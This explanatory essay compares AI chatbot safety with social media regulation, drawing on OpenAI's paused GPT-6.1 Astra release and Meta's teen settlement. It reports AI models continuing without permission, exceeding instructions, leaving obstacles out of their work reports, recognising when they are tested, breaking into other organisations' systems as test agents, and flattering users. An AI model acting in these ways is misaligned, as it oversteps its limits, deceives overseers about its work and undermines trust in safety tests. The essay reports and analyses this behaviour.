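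OpenAI's decision to pause the release of GPT-6.1 Astra involved a trade-off. Earlier models gave up when a task became difficult, a fault that staff called "laziness". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was better in this respect, but OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk that the model would carry on without permission. A launch rule based only on how many tasks the model finished could have favoured releasing it.

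This is good evidence that a chatbot company can forgo a release for safety, especially as the decision came just before OpenAI's developer conference. But the fault had nothing to do with engagement. A business that lets a model work on its files doesn't want it to exceed its instructions or misreport the results, so OpenAI's customers and its safety staff probably wanted the same thing. Flattery is a harder test because many users like it. The decision also followed months of publicity about OpenAI's test agents breaking into other organisations' systems, so it fits the pattern of companies acting under outside pressure.

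The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months later and days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's own safety document reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's and Sol's descriptions of their work are more likely than GPT-6 Astra's to leave out obstacles they met. This resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, and Infobae reports that OpenAI is still investigating the cause. The new Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results harder to trust.

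OpenAI accepted a loss of usefulness in its GPT-6.2 models. They can find and exploit software flaws well enough to reach the company's highest risk level for cybersecurity, so it tightened their default limits. It acknowledges that the limits block some legitimate research and make the models less helpful than GPT-6 Astra on permitted security tasks. OpenAI published these weaknesses itself, whereas the public learned of Facebook's internal findings mainly through leaks. OpenAI may not be as open about sycophancy or how often users return, but such results could now appear in the same public record.

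### Meta's settlement and the case for regulation

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories that accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook children. A federal judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. In an interview for LBC's *Facebook whistleblower at centre of The Social Reckoning film reveals 'extreme worry'*, Haugen welcomed the deal's limits on hours and notifications but pointed out that they protect only children in the United States.

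According to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), users under 18 get two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent agrees to change this. Messaging doesn't count. Teens can choose a feed that Meta's algorithm has not personalised, and a parent can require it, but the algorithmic feed remains the default. Most of the terms last ten years. The Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026) adds that an independent auditor will monitor compliance for the same period.

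The settlement leaves the ranking formula to Meta. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified in the case, praised the deal's measurable targets for checking ages but said it "allows Meta to define harm". In The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026), he compares the daily limit to allowing someone two hours of cigarettes. His objection would apply even more strongly to a chatbot, because a single conversation about a quarrel made participants less willing to apologise. A time limit might reduce emotional dependence but would not improve the advice.

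The age checks are more directly useful for chatbots. Meta's tools are allowed to mistake no more than 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. A chatbot company that offers teenagers a safer version also has to identify them. OpenAI announced "ChatGPT for Teens" a week before the settlement and said it used more than 2,000 signals to recognise users under 18, according to DT Next's *Here’s What Is Changing for Teens on Instagram and Facebook*. Without an error limit like Meta's, outsiders can't tell how many teenagers OpenAI misses.

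Rules for AI mostly concern testing. Belli calls the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 the most meaningful of them, and writes that both rely mainly on companies to assess themselves. The company chooses the method, defines the harmful behaviour and publishes its own safety framework without outside confirmation. As he describes them, these laws would not have required anyone to check whether the use of return rates was making ChatGPT more flattering. He prefers the approach of European food law, which defines what is safe and has national authorities take their own samples.

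Schneier thinks the biggest mistake with social media was leaving it unregulated, and he fears that the industry's donations will lead Congress to repeat it with AI. He expects the damage to be greater this time because social media affects how people communicate, while AI will also affect how they learn, plan their days, write laws and diagnose diseases. Belli adds that there is less time to act. By his figures, ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in about two months, while Instagram took two and a half years.

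Neither argument depends on chatbots resembling feeds in every way. Belli's depends on companies setting their own tests and controlling outsiders' access to data. This similarity is well supported, as OpenAI released HH without a release test for sycophancy. Outside checks are more necessary for chatbots because conversations are private and users are contented. The differences in favour of chatbots, chiefly business revenue and the cost of computing, are weakest for the companion apps where engagement matters most.

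The main difficulty is choosing what to regulate. A rule on how agreeable a chatbot may be would require officials to decide when reassurance becomes flattery, and in the United States it might conflict with the First Amendment. Requiring companies to publish sycophancy tests and the results of long experiments would avoid much of this problem and help regulators judge whether stricter rules are needed.

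Any such rule would work better if it applied to every company. Meta says teenagers restricted on one app move to another, so it will pay about $5.3 billion of its $18 billion settlement only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay matching sums. Adults can change chatbots just as easily, so a company that reduced flattery on its own might lose users to a rival that hadn't.
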